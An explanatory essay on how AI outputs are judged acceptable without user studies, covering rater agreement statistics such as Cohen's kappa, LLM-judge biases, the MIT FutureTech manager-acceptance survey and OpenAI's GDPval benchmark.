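# Evaluator judgment in place of user studies: deciding when an AI output is acceptable without major revision

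## What an acceptance judgement is and how it is checked

People who build or study AI assistants often rely on acceptance judgements to decide whether an assistant's output is good enough. In an acceptance judgement, an evaluator decides whether someone could use the output as it is, or with no more than a stated amount of editing. The evaluator may be a person or a program, but did not ask for the output and will not use it. The user is someone outside the evaluating team who brings their own need to the assistant and is affected by the result. Researchers can also run a user study, in which they record users' ratings, behaviour or results while the users work on tasks with the system. User studies take longer and cost more, and much evaluation is done without them.

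Suppose a financial adviser asks an assistant to draft a two-page memo for a client on whether to refinance a loan. The memo is the deliverable, the finished file or text that the assistant hands over at the end of the task. The acceptance judgement is whether the adviser could send the memo without major revision. This is separate from four other questions about the memo. To judge whether it is correct, someone can check the interest figures against the loan documents. A reader can decide whether it is better than another draft even if both are poor. The adviser would have to say whether she was satisfied with it. Nobody can tell from the memo alone whether it helped, in that the client understood the choice or the adviser saved an hour.

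The answers can differ. A memo with every figure right may still be unsendable because half of it is caveats and this client stops reading after the first paragraph. The adviser may also be delighted with a draft that contains an error she has not noticed, in which case an evaluator who checks the figures is the better judge.

### The wording of the question

The result of an acceptance judgement depends heavily on the exact question the evaluator answers. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), 21 investment bankers made 172 assessments of spreadsheets, slides and documents produced by two leading AI models of early 2026. They rated how close each deliverable was to something they would send to their boss, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as it is). They also said whether they would start again from scratch or work from the AI's version, and how likely a bad outcome, such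 as a lost deal or harsh feedback, would be if they submitted it untouched. A banker could say without contradiction that a file needs moderate edits, that she would build on it, and that sending it as it stood would probably go badly.

The acceptance threshold is the lowest score that counts as acceptable, and the acceptance rate is the share of outputs that reach it. No deliverable got a 5, so with the threshold at 5 the bankers' acceptance rate would have been zero. The team therefore also counted a 4 ("needs light edits") as acceptable.

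Other teams set a lower threshold. *DrawAI* (2026), a benchmark for turning flat images into editable PowerPoint files, also uses a five-point scale, but its threshold is 3, the score for a usable starting point that still needs substantial work. A 3 from the bankers meant "some substantive fixes" and counted as a failure. Two acceptance rates of 60% may therefore reflect work of quite different quality, and they are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used for each.

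*LiveFigure* (2026), which tests AI-drawn scientific illustrations, partly avoids relying on an acceptance threshold. Seven doctoral researchers edited each draft until they thought it fit for a leading academic paper, and the evaluating team counted the edits. The result is a measure of the work needed, whereas the other two studies give a verdict. The method still involves an acceptance judgement, because the researchers decide when to stop editing.

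### Why teams use evaluators

Cost and speed are the first reasons to use an evaluator in place of users. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing collects labels that mark a web page as useful or not for a given search. Ideally the searchers themselves would supply the labels, but Bing cannot gather enough that way. A Microsoft employee cost eight times as much as a typical crowd worker (someone doing small paid tasks online) and produced a hundredth as many labels. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to act as the evaluator, cost a twentieth as much as the crowd worker and worked ten times as fast. Those figures are for GPT-4 and Bing's own contracts, but they give an idea of why an LLM judge is tempting.

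*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) starts from the same cost considerations, and criticises teams for the usual practice of reporting how often the LLM judge agrees with people and treating that agreement as grounds for dropping human raters. It proposes a two-stage design in which the LLM judge rates every output, human experts rate a sample, and a statistical estimator uses the experts' ratings to correct the LLM's. This is a better use of a cheap evaluator, but it corrects the LLM's ratings towards those of experts, who may themselves be evaluators rather than users.

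Confidentiality matters too, because the adviser's request comes with a client's loan documents and she may have no right to let a research team watch. An invented client avoids this problem, but then no real adviser needs the memo. Evaluators also make tests easier to repeat. A team can run the same hundred tasks on each new model and apply the same criteria, whereas users learn, change jobs and bring different problems each month. The accuracy of the program that graded files for Lau and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points between runs.

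Expertise is probably the best argument for using evaluators instead of users. A user who cannot read a balance sheet cannot tell whether the one in front of her is sound. Experts miss things too if they go by general impression. When the same team went back to bankers who had compared pairs of deliverables, many admitted they had not checked whether key spreadsheet cells held live formulas or typed-in numbers. In banking that difference can make a financial model useless, and experts catch it when they work from a written list of criteria.

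### What a user has that an evaluator lacks

A user knows what she wanted, but outsiders get it wrong in ways that extra effort does not fix. Thomas and colleagues give the example of someone who types a query only to reach a particular website. A labeller who does not realise this gives that site no special credit. If all the labellers share the misunderstanding, collecting more labels from them only repeats it. The researchers therefore separate first-party ratings, given by the person who made the request or held the conversation, from third-party ratings, given by someone who only reads the record. Google gives its raters more than 170 pages of guidelines to bring their judgements closer to what searchers want.

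The adviser also has context that the assistant was never given. She knows that this client turned down a similar loan last year and why. An evaluator who has only the request and the memo must guess at such context or judge the memo for an average client.

Most evaluation scores one answer to one request, but a user who gets a half-right memo will ask for a shorter version or a different interest rate. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested assistants on an opening request and two follow-ups, and every model did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request. This result shows that scoring only the first answer overstates how well an assistant handles a conversation. A program simulated the users, so the test doesn't show how real people would have coped.

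*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sorts these differences along three lines. An evaluation can cover the final output or the whole process of getting there. It can take the view of a third party or of the person doing the task. And it can measure quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment and satisfaction. These choices combine into eight kinds of measurement, of which the standard benchmark covers one, a third party's view of the quality of the output. The study recorded 1,015 sessions of people using four language models for tasks such as crosswords and summaries. Models that scored better on the standard measurement did not always do better with people, and in some cases the model that scored worst did as well as the others or better. These models were of the GPT-3 generation, far weaker than today's, so their particular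 rankings are of historical interest only, but the eight-way division still holds.

Last, the user bears the consequences, since her name is on the memo. The bankers' question about bad outcomes was meant to put evaluators in that position, but they were imagining a boss and faced no consequences themselves.

### Reliability and validity

Whether an evaluator can stand in for a user depends on the reliability and validity of the evaluator's judgements. Reliability is how closely repeated judgements of the same output agree, whether they come from different evaluators or from one evaluator on different days. Validity is how closely a judgement corresponds to what it stands in for, here the user's satisfaction or benefit.

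Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the distinction between reliability and validity from measurement theory in the social sciences, where it corresponds to two kinds of error. Random error makes results vary when the same procedure is repeated, which reduces reliability. Systematic error shifts results in the same direction every time, which reduces validity. An evaluator who passes a memo in the morning and fails the same memo in the afternoon is making a random error. One who fails every memo that lacks an executive summary, even though the client never reads the summaries, is making a systematic error, which repeating the test will not reveal.

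Chehbouni and colleagues list seven parts of validity, a few of which bear directly on acceptance judgements. A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant, for instance if "sendable" includes tone as well as arithmetic. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. It has predictive validity if it predicts something observable, such as whether the adviser sends the memo, and this is the only one of these that requires finding out what happened next.

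### Cohen's kappa

The obvious way to check reliability is to give two evaluators the same outputs and count how often they agree. The trouble is that two people who both accept most of what they see will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts the luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

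A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance. Say two evaluators each judge 100 memos:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two evaluators agree on 60 + 15 = 75 memos, so observed agreement is 75%. If each evaluator kept the same acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random, both would accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the memos and both would reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so chance agreement is 60%. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, which means that agreement beyond chance is a little over a third of the maximum possible.

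On a 1977 scale that many papers still use, 0.375 counts as "fair" agreement, although James points out that not all researchers accept such cut-offs. The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 memos, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6, and James recommends printing that range beside the figure.

The same calculation can compare evaluators with users, whose acceptance rates can be badly misleading if they match but the accepted memos differ. Suppose evaluators and users each accept 70 of 100 memos, but only 50 memos are accepted by both. Then evaluators alone accept 20, users alone accept 20, and both groups reject 10, so they agree on 60. Chance alone would give 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 58% agreement, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.05.

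Evaluators and users both accept 70% of the memos, but an evaluator's verdict on a given memo is almost no help in predicting whether users will accept it. Users accept 71% of the memos that evaluators pass (50 of 70) and 67% of those that evaluators fail (20 of 30). A team that cares only about the overall rate might still be able to rely on evaluators if the two rates also match for the next system, but these results don't guarantee that they will.

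### When one verdict dominates

A well-known weakness of kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when evaluators give nearly everything the same verdict. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports ratings of a summary's form that were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. If two evaluators both accept 90 memos out of 100, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects, they agree on 90%. But each accepts 95% overall, so they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa falls just below zero.

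Some researchers respond by changing the measure. The validators for *RupeeBias* (2026) found nearly all the translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, acceptable. The study left out Cohen's kappa as uninformative and reported a variant that depends only on observed agreement and the number of possible ratings. By that measure, agreement on the translations was "almost perfect". With two possible ratings, the variant is twice the observed agreement, minus one, so the memos in the last example would score 0.80 where kappa gives −0.05.

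Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The variant is algebraically the same as a coefficient from 1954 which, as James explains, assumes that every rating is equally likely to begin with. That assumption is false when almost everything passes. A high value then shows that the validators rarely disagreed, but not that they would have recognised a bad translation, since they saw hardly any. Likewise, when very few translations are accepted, a high value does not show that the validators would have recognised a good one.

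Ordinary kappa is too strict for ratings on a scale because it treats 4 versus 5 as the same disagreement as 1 versus 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. Krippendorff's alpha, which *DrawAI* uses, also handles more than two evaluators and missing ratings.

The bankers' ratings show why the choice matters. Lau and colleagues report that if one banker found a deliverable acceptable, a second was 3.68 times more likely to accept it. Yet when one banker chose one of the better ratings, agreement was well below 50%. Both can be true. For example, if second bankers accepted 11% of the deliverables the first had rejected, a ratio of 3.68 would mean they accepted only about 40% of those the first had accepted.

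### The same evaluator two weeks later

Some disagreement between evaluators comes from people judging inconsistently rather than from differences in their standards. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 crowd workers to label 200 short texts, for instance as offensive or not, and then to label them again two weeks later. On average, the workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time.

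Two evaluators with identical standards who are equally inconsistent would agree with each other only about as often as each agrees with their own earlier judgements. Inconsistency alone could therefore explain most of the disagreement in the experiment. The study was small and did not test acceptance judgements. The researchers also deliberately chose texts that earlier labellers had disagreed about, so agreement is probably higher than 74% on easier material. The same researchers searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56, under 0.07%, that reported whether raters agreed with themselves.

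The experiment did not show that the check could also reveal why raters disagree, as they had hoped. They reasoned that disagreement between raters who were each consistent would suggest real differences of view, while inconsistent raters would suggest a vague or difficult question. Two specialists tried to mark which texts were subjective and which were ambiguous, but they often disagreed, and their labels did not explain the pattern.

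### Why high agreement does not show validity

Evaluators can raise their agreement by writing shared rules, even if those rules have nothing to do with users. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) had pairs of researchers rate chatbot replies, compare notes, write rules for the awkward cases and rate again. Two of the pairs repeated this on the same replies until their average kappa passed 0.7, a level that many researchers treat as sufficient. The researchers in each pair then agreed more with each other than with the other pair. One pair had judged "information content" by how specific a reply was, and the other by its length and factual correctness. Crowd workers who were given the pairs' rules also agreed less across groups than within them. When they rated how human a reply seemed, kappa was 0.19 among those using the first pair's rules, 0.30 among those using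 the second pair's, and 0.09 across the two groups. If either pair had published only its own kappa of 0.7, readers would not have known that another careful pair had measured something different.

Agreement between raters can rise for bad reasons. James notes that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgements, which may match more often, and that experts with similar backgrounds may share a bias.

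An LLM judge can be very consistent and still be wrong, because a program can repeat its mistakes almost perfectly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had language models choose the better of two answers, and showed each pair in both orders. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts, yet the share of wins it gave to the first-placed answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an impartial judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same bias, while the least affected of the 21 judges was off by only 0.2 points. Repeating the test in the same order, however many times, would not have shown which judges were biased.

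Teams often defend an LLM judge by saying that it agrees with people. Such agreement is evidence of convergent validity, but Chehbouni and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody has established that the human ratings were valid. Their example is "fluency" in SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition that covered the grammar and writing quality of individual sentences. Later studies compared LLM judges with those ratings but gave the judges a different definition, or none, and scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A correlation between the two sets of scores does not establish what either set measured.

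In the banking study, too, reviewers agreed more on the less relevant question. When they marked deliverables against a list of narrow pass-or-fail criteria, often more than a hundred per task, they agreed 84.6% of the time, with kappas between 0.69 and 0.82. They agreed far less on whether a file was nearly ready to send. That vaguer question is still worth keeping because it is the one a boss or a client would ask, and Lau and colleagues warn that a deliverable can score above 95% on the criteria and still not be fit for a client.

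## Workers judging whether a manager would accept AI text without edits

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, examines how AI progress reaches ordinary work. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. In a rising tide, models improve gradually at short and long tasks alike. To tell the two apart, the team needed verdicts on thousands of AI answers to work tasks, so it surveyed workers from 22 families of occupations and asked whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

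The first version, from April 2026, reports 17,205 ratings covering just over 3,000 tasks. Mertens and colleagues released a larger version on 21 July 2026, with 60,845 ratings and 6,648 tasks. Both versions report an overall acceptance rate of 60%, though many of their other figures differ.

### From a job database to a rated answer

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. It lists 18,786 tasks, many of them physical. The team used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a text-only language model could cut the time a worker needs by more than 10%, and it selected 11,768.

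GPT-5 then wrote six concrete examples of each task, each at most about 150 words long. One example for preparing itemised restaurant bills describes a restaurant whose payment system fails at 5:45 p.m. while a party of five wants three handwritten bills. The team also used GPT-5 to check that each example covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only text as output and contained all the necessary information. GPT-5 rewrote failed examples up to ten times, and 11,536 tasks passed.

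The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, so even the newest are now more than a year old. All were given the same prompt. The models range from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to very small ones such as Google's Gemma 3 1B, so the overall 60% understates what the best could do.

The team recruited raters through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Raters had to live in the United States and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. Each rater chose a task from a list for that occupation, confirmed that the example was clear, realistic and representative, and scored answers from five models.

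The researchers did not tell raters that AI had written the answers. *Rising Tides*, a blog post drafted with the help of AI, objects that Prolific advertises to AI developers, so raters may have guessed. This is plausible, but the post gives no evidence about what raters believed, and a rater who suspected AI could have been stricter or more lenient.

### Where "without major revision" falls on the scale

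Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. In paraphrase, the scale runs as follows:

| Score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Start again from scratch |
| 2 | Change almost everything |
| 3 | Change most of it |
| 4 | Usable after major edits |
| 5 | Usable after moderate edits |
| 6 | Usable after minor edits |
| 7 | Usable as it is, but only just good enough |
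| 8 | Usable as it is, and of average quality |
| 9 | Usable as it is, and of superior quality |

The headline acceptance rate of 60% counts only scores of 7 or higher. "Without major revision" is a looser standard that would also include scores of 5 and 6, since only a score of 4 or lower calls for major edits or worse. In the April version, the tenth-percentile score is 4, so at least 10% of the ratings were 4 or lower. The April acceptance rate under the looser standard is therefore between 60% and 90%.

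The July figures narrow the range. Mertens and colleagues report that 60.0% of ratings were 7 or higher, 49.7% were 8 or higher and 27.0% were 9, with a mean of 6.92. The 40% of ratings below 7 must therefore average about 4.9. None of them can exceed 6, so at least 44% of them must be a 5 or a 6 to reach that average, which puts at least 77% of all ratings at 5 or above. The tenth percentile is again 4, so the upper limit is still 90%.

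The same July ratings therefore support an acceptance rate of 27%, 50%, 60% or something between 77% and 90%, depending on the threshold.

Scores of 8 and 9 also depend on how the AI's text compares with human work. The raters had to make that comparison from memory, whereas experts in OpenAI's GDPval see a professional's work alongside the AI's.

### Nine minutes or three hours

The choice of threshold has an even larger effect when results are stated as the length of task a model can do. Mertens and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which relates the odds of acceptance to the time a person would need for the task:

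log-odds of acceptance = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

Here α sets the overall level and β is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times longer. With length in minutes and a threshold of 7, the April estimates are α = 1.09 and β = −0.31. The median task took 2.5 hours, or 150 minutes, which gives log-odds of about 0.42 and an acceptance rate of 60%. With a threshold of 8, the estimates are α = 0.62 and β = −0.30, and the acceptance rate for the same task is 49%.

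That is a fall of 11 percentage points. Making a task ten times longer lowers the acceptance rate by only 7.6 points, starting from 60%. Because the rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in it corresponds to a large change in task length. In April, Mertens and colleagues estimated that, at a threshold of 7, half the answers from the best models of the second quarter of 2024 would be acceptable on tasks of about three hours. At a threshold of 8, the length fell to nine minutes. At 9, the models did not reach 50% at any length.

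More data can move the estimate just as far. In the July version, estimated acceptance for the same quarter is 56.6% on a 2.75-hour task, at a threshold of 7. This is less than seven points above the April estimate for a slightly longer task. But the July curve reaches 50% at a task length of about 20 hours, compared with three hours in the April version. The researchers prefer to measure progress by changes in the acceptance rate, and warn that on a nearly flat curve a tiny improvement can look like a huge gain in task length.

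The survey's main conclusion depends much less on the threshold. In the April data β is −0.31 at a threshold of 7, −0.30 at 8 and −0.23 at 9. At all three thresholds the curve is flat and newer models did better than older ones. The survey is therefore better evidence that models were improving across many kinds of text task than of how much work a firm could hand over to them.

### The imagined manager

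Workers in the survey guessed whether a manager would accept the AI text without edits, and the manager stood in for whoever needed the work. The statistical tables label the result "manager acceptance", but the researchers did not ask managers to judge work they had requested.

There is a reasonable case for asking workers to guess what a manager would accept, because they have had their own work approved and sent back and know roughly what passes. The question also directs raters towards their workplace's usual standard and away from their own taste. For example, a financial adviser who dislikes bullet points may still know that her manager accepts them.

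Managers differ in strictness, so two raters with the same opinion of an answer can give it a 6 and an 8 because one pictures a strict manager and the other a lenient one. A rater may also ignore the manager and score by personal preference. If workers generally overestimate, or generally underestimate, how strict their managers are, the whole survey has a systematic error.

In many of the tasks, the manager is not the person most affected. In the restaurant example, a $12 starter is half price before 6 p.m. and is split between two bills, so each bill should show $3. An answer that the paper gives as a bad example charges $6 on each, so with tax the guests pay $6.48 too much. The rater noticed factual errors in that answer, but a busy restaurant manager might have approved it at a glance. "Would a manager accept this?" can mean after a quick look or after a proper check, and the verdict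 here depends on which is meant. The Remote Labor Index has a related difficulty with its imagined "reasonable client".

The first substitution would be fairly easy to test. The team could ask managers in those occupations to rate some of the same answers without seeing the workers' scores, then calculate Cohen's kappa between the two groups. Testing the second would require real requests, because nobody was waiting for answers to invented ones such as the restaurant bill.

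News reports tended to omit that workers were guessing what a manager would accept. Fortune (2026), for example, described the aim as finding out how often AI could produce work that a manager would find acceptable. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported that models in 2024 could complete roughly half of text-based tasks at a minimally acceptable level. The April paper gave that figure for tasks lasting three to four hours.

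### One rater for each example

Only one participant scored the five answers to each example, so the survey provides no measure of agreement between raters, such as kappa. The workers may have agreed with one another more than the bankers did, because their material was shorter and simpler, but the data can't confirm this.

Having only one rater per task is less of a problem for the overall acceptance rate than for individual tasks. If some raters are strict and others lenient, the differences largely cancel out over thousands of people, and the researchers' error margins account for each person giving five scores. The design also helps when comparing models, because one person scores all five answers to an example by the same standard. The researchers would have needed a second rater to draw firm conclusions about a single task, or to tell a difficult task from a harsh rater.

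Acceptance rates are also less reliable for small groups of occupations. In April, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest rate of any family, at 72.5%, but this was based on 120 ratings, or about 24 examples with one rater each. In July, the family had 920 ratings and a rate of 69.0%.

The same person also estimated how long the task would take, usually after reading the answers. Errors in these estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found a much steeper curve on research and software tasks. In the July version, Mertens and colleagues calculate that the workers' estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think that is implausible, though they accept that the errors may have flattened the curve somewhat. They think the gap is more likely to exist because METR's tasks have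 more clear-cut answers.

### The ratings that the team threw out

The team discarded 34.6% of its data for the April version. By July the share was 43.0%, and the team replaced the discarded data with new ratings. It removed people who failed more than one of four attention checks, rushed through the pages, contradicted themselves, gave implausible task times or varied their scores very little.

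Most of these rules are sensible on a platform where people are paid to finish surveys. The last one is less clear-cut because it depends on the scores themselves. A worker who honestly thinks five answers all deserve an 8 looks much like one who clicks the same button five times. Removing such workers could shift the acceptance rate in either direction.

The researchers checked whether carelessness affected the results among the raters they kept. In the July data, about 40% of the ratings came from people who had failed one attention check, and the rest came from people who had failed none. The two groups' curves are almost identical, and both imply an acceptance rate of about 60% on a task of median length. For some occupations, the researchers could also verify participants' work history, and they found no meaningful difference between those participants and the others. These checks make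 it unlikely that the 60% comes from inattentive or unqualified raters, but they cannot reveal a bias that careful, experienced raters share.

The team also dropped data from raters who, after scoring the answers, said they did not have enough information and context to judge them. This protects the quality of the scores, but it also affects which kinds of work the survey covers. It removes the cases where an outsider cannot tell whether an answer is good and a user's own knowledge counts most.

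### Short answers to self-contained tasks

The prompt told models to answer in no more than 700 words, to reduce the raters' workload. One example task is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum, job rotations and a plan to measure the results. The rater thought this task would take a week. Another is to create a presentation of 10 to 12 slides. A 700-word answer has room for only an outline of either.

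The researchers reply that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely mattered. They add that if the limit did hurt long tasks, it would have made the curve steeper, but the curve was flat. The first reply is not entirely convincing, because the prompt also told models to write less than 700 words where possible. A model that follows this instruction will stay well below the limit even when the task needs twenty pages.

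The second reply assumes that raters marked short answers down. They may instead have judged the outline only as an outline, while still estimating the time needed for the full programme. Long tasks would then look easier than they are, and the curve would be too flat. *Rising Tides* raises a similar worry that raters may have grown tired or generous on longer tasks. Neither explanation has been tested, but comparing capped and uncapped answers to the same long tasks would be a good start.

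Each example also had to contain everything needed to complete it. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes work that involves opening and editing files or going back and forth with other people. They answer this in part by noting that raters confirmed every example was realistic and representative. Even so, some examples are far removed from the job. The O*NET task of helping students with coursework outside class became a request to outline how one would run a 30-minute video session, though most of a tutor's work happens in the session itself. GPT-5 had instructions to mark down examples that only plan an activity, but this one was still included.

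In an invented workplace, "no edits" can't be taken quite literally either. One task asks for a session to train 25 staff on new login software, with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. An answer that the paper presents as good includes neither the guide nor the quiz. The answer says to provide links to them and leaves a blank for the help desk's phone number. A real trainer would have to write the guide and quiz and look up the number before running the session.

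In the banking study, the bankers would have sent none of the files as they stood, whereas 60% of the answers in this survey counted as usable without edits, even though they came from older and often much weaker models. The bankers may have been stricter, but much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A few hundred words in reply to a complete brief are much easier to get right than a financial model in a working spreadsheet.

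### High scores and limited adoption

In April the researchers asked why firms, especially those outside high-tech industries, still make limited use of models that do so well on so many tasks. They left the answer to future work. The adoption study they cited dates from 2024, before the newest models in the survey existed, so part of the gap between performance and use may be delay.

They also give several reasons why high acceptance need not lead to use. The models in the survey received all the information they needed, while a firm has to collect it from its own systems and may face legal limits on sharing it. Fitting AI into existing work also costs money, which is a greater burden for small firms. The April sample probably included too many occupations that are easy to survey, which may also be easier to automate. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business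 school, quotes Mertens as saying that the success rates do not show what share of tasks "can or should be automated today". Neil Thompson, who directs the group, argues in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026) that firms will give work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, regardless of what a demonstration shows it can do.

The time saved by using AI depends on the acceptance rate and on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, 60% of AI answers are acceptable and a worker redoes the rest from scratch. If checking each answer takes 10 minutes, the average time per task is 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes, which saves 26 minutes. If checking takes more than 36 minutes, doing the task by hand is quicker. The saving would often be larger than this, because many rejected answers need only moderate or minor edits. But for the restaurant bills, which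 the rater thought would take five minutes, checking every line could take nearly as long as writing them out.

The time needed to check AI answers could fully explain why they score highly but get little use. Alternatively, real managers might accept fewer of the answers than the workers guessed. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations from the survey alone. They would have to give workers AI answers to their own current tasks, then record which ones their managers approved and how long the checking took.

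## Experts comparing AI work with a professional's in GDPval

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark in which experts compare an AI's deliverable with a professional's version of the same work. OpenAI announced it in September 2025, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, pharmacists and film editors, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and the main results are for those.

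### From a real job to a ranking

The task writers had worked in their occupation for at least four years, and for 14 on average. They turned work from their own careers into requests, attached the files needed and supplied a finished deliverable. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues gives an example from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The request is for a PDF showing staff how to book club accommodation for incoming members. One attached file lists the steps and another contains the screenshots. At least three reviewers checked each task before it entered the benchmark.

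Other experts from the same occupation read the request and its files, ranked unlabelled deliverables from the AI and the professional, and explained their choice in writing. They could also call a tie. Seven models each made three attempts at every task, and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of them.

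These graders are evaluators in the same sense as the bankers and the surveyed workers. The concierge's colleagues, who would have to follow the booking instructions, did not take part. The task writer is closest to a user because the task is from her own job, but she would have recognised her own file, so she could not have graded it blind.

### How far the experts agreed

Agreement between experts who graded the same deliverable averaged 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracted the difference between two experts' scores from 1. If one expert called a tie and the other called a win, they counted as half in agreement.

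The researchers did not report Cohen's kappa, on the grounds that it suits ordered verdicts less well. That reason is not very strong, because weighted kappa is designed for ordered verdicts. If a model wins 39% of its comparisons, as GPT-5 did, and ties are ignored, two experts would agree by chance 0.39² + 0.61² = 52% of the time, and 71% agreement would give a kappa of roughly 0.39. The true value for GPT-5 is probably lower, because the experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's.

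This much disagreement makes any single verdict doubtful, but it matters less for a win rate averaged over 1,980 comparisons, unless many experts share a bias.

Incomplete blinding is one possible source of such bias. The team removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares, which a professional would probably have removed. An expert who recognised the AI's version could have scored it lower out of distrust or higher out of surprise. Researchers could roughly estimate the effect by asking graders to guess which file came from the AI and comparing the scores given by those who guessed correctly with the rest.

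The written explanations record only what the experts noticed. The team sorted them into types of failure and found factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's deliverables, missing content in 5.4% and broken formatting in 5.1%. A wrong figure may take an hour to find, much longer than a formatting problem. The 2.2% is best treated as a minimum because experts can miss such errors, as did the bankers who overlooked typed-in numbers in spreadsheets.

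### The automated grader

OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That is only five percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another, but by the rough calculation above, kappa would be 0.29 instead of 0.39, or about a quarter less agreement beyond chance.

The grader may also be biased towards some models. *GDPval* from Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, reports that GPT-5's work at its low effort setting scored 47.3%, give or take 6.2 points, with the automated grader. OpenAI's official leaderboard listed 31.9% for wins alone and 34.6% with ties. Inspect Evals gave the model somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap. But Patwardhan and colleagues had found that the grader matched experts less well on OpenAI's more capable models, and they cite earlier evidence that models tend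 to rate their own output more highly.

A 13-point difference in the score is a much bigger problem than the agreement figures suggest, particularly for anyone comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's. Those figures alone would lead a developer to expect a grader only slightly noisier than an expert. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls the grader less reliable than experts and says the company does not use it to replace them.

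### Losing to a professional and being unusable

Ranking two deliverables establishes which is better, but an acceptance judgement requires deciding whether one is good enough by itself. A financial adviser may prefer a senior colleague's memo to the AI's even though the AI's is good enough to send. If both memos are poor, she can still rank one above the other but can't send either.

Unlike the nine-point scale in the manager survey, a relative standard does not require experts to agree on what "minor edits" means. A team can also keep scores from getting stuck at the top by replacing the professional's work with something stronger. But the win rate depends on who the professionals are. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants as task writers, so GPT-5 would probably have won more often against typical members of the same occupations.

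Users normally have to judge whether an output is acceptable on its own, because they have no professional's version to compare it with. To find out how bad GPT-5's losses were, the researchers asked other experts to sort the losing deliverables into four categories. The paper gives rounded shares for three of them, and the share for "acceptable but subpar", the most common verdict, is the remainder. The last column assumes that GPT-5 lost every comparison it did not win, or 61% of the total.

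| Second expert's verdict | Share of losses | Share of all GPT-5 deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's version was better after all | 23% | 14% |
| Acceptable but subpar | about 48% | 29% |
| Bad and not fit for use | about 26% | 16% |
| Catastrophic if used | about 3% | 2% |

If all wins and the losses in the first two rows count as passes, GPT-5's acceptance rate is 39 + 14 + 29 = 82%.

Ties make little difference to this estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues define the 39% as the share of deliverables that experts rated better than the professional's, so it excludes ties. On the official leaderboard, ties made up 2.7% of results for GPT-5 at low effort. If ties were as common here, and each counts as a pass, the acceptance rate is 83%.

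The assumption that every win is usable matters more. Second experts overturned 23% of GPT-5's losses, and they would presumably have overturned some of its wins if asked to review them. Suppose they had overturned 23% of the wins too, and that 29 out of 77 of those overturned wins were unusable, the same proportion as among the losses they upheld. About 3% of all deliverables would then move from pass to fail, and the acceptance rate would be about 79%.

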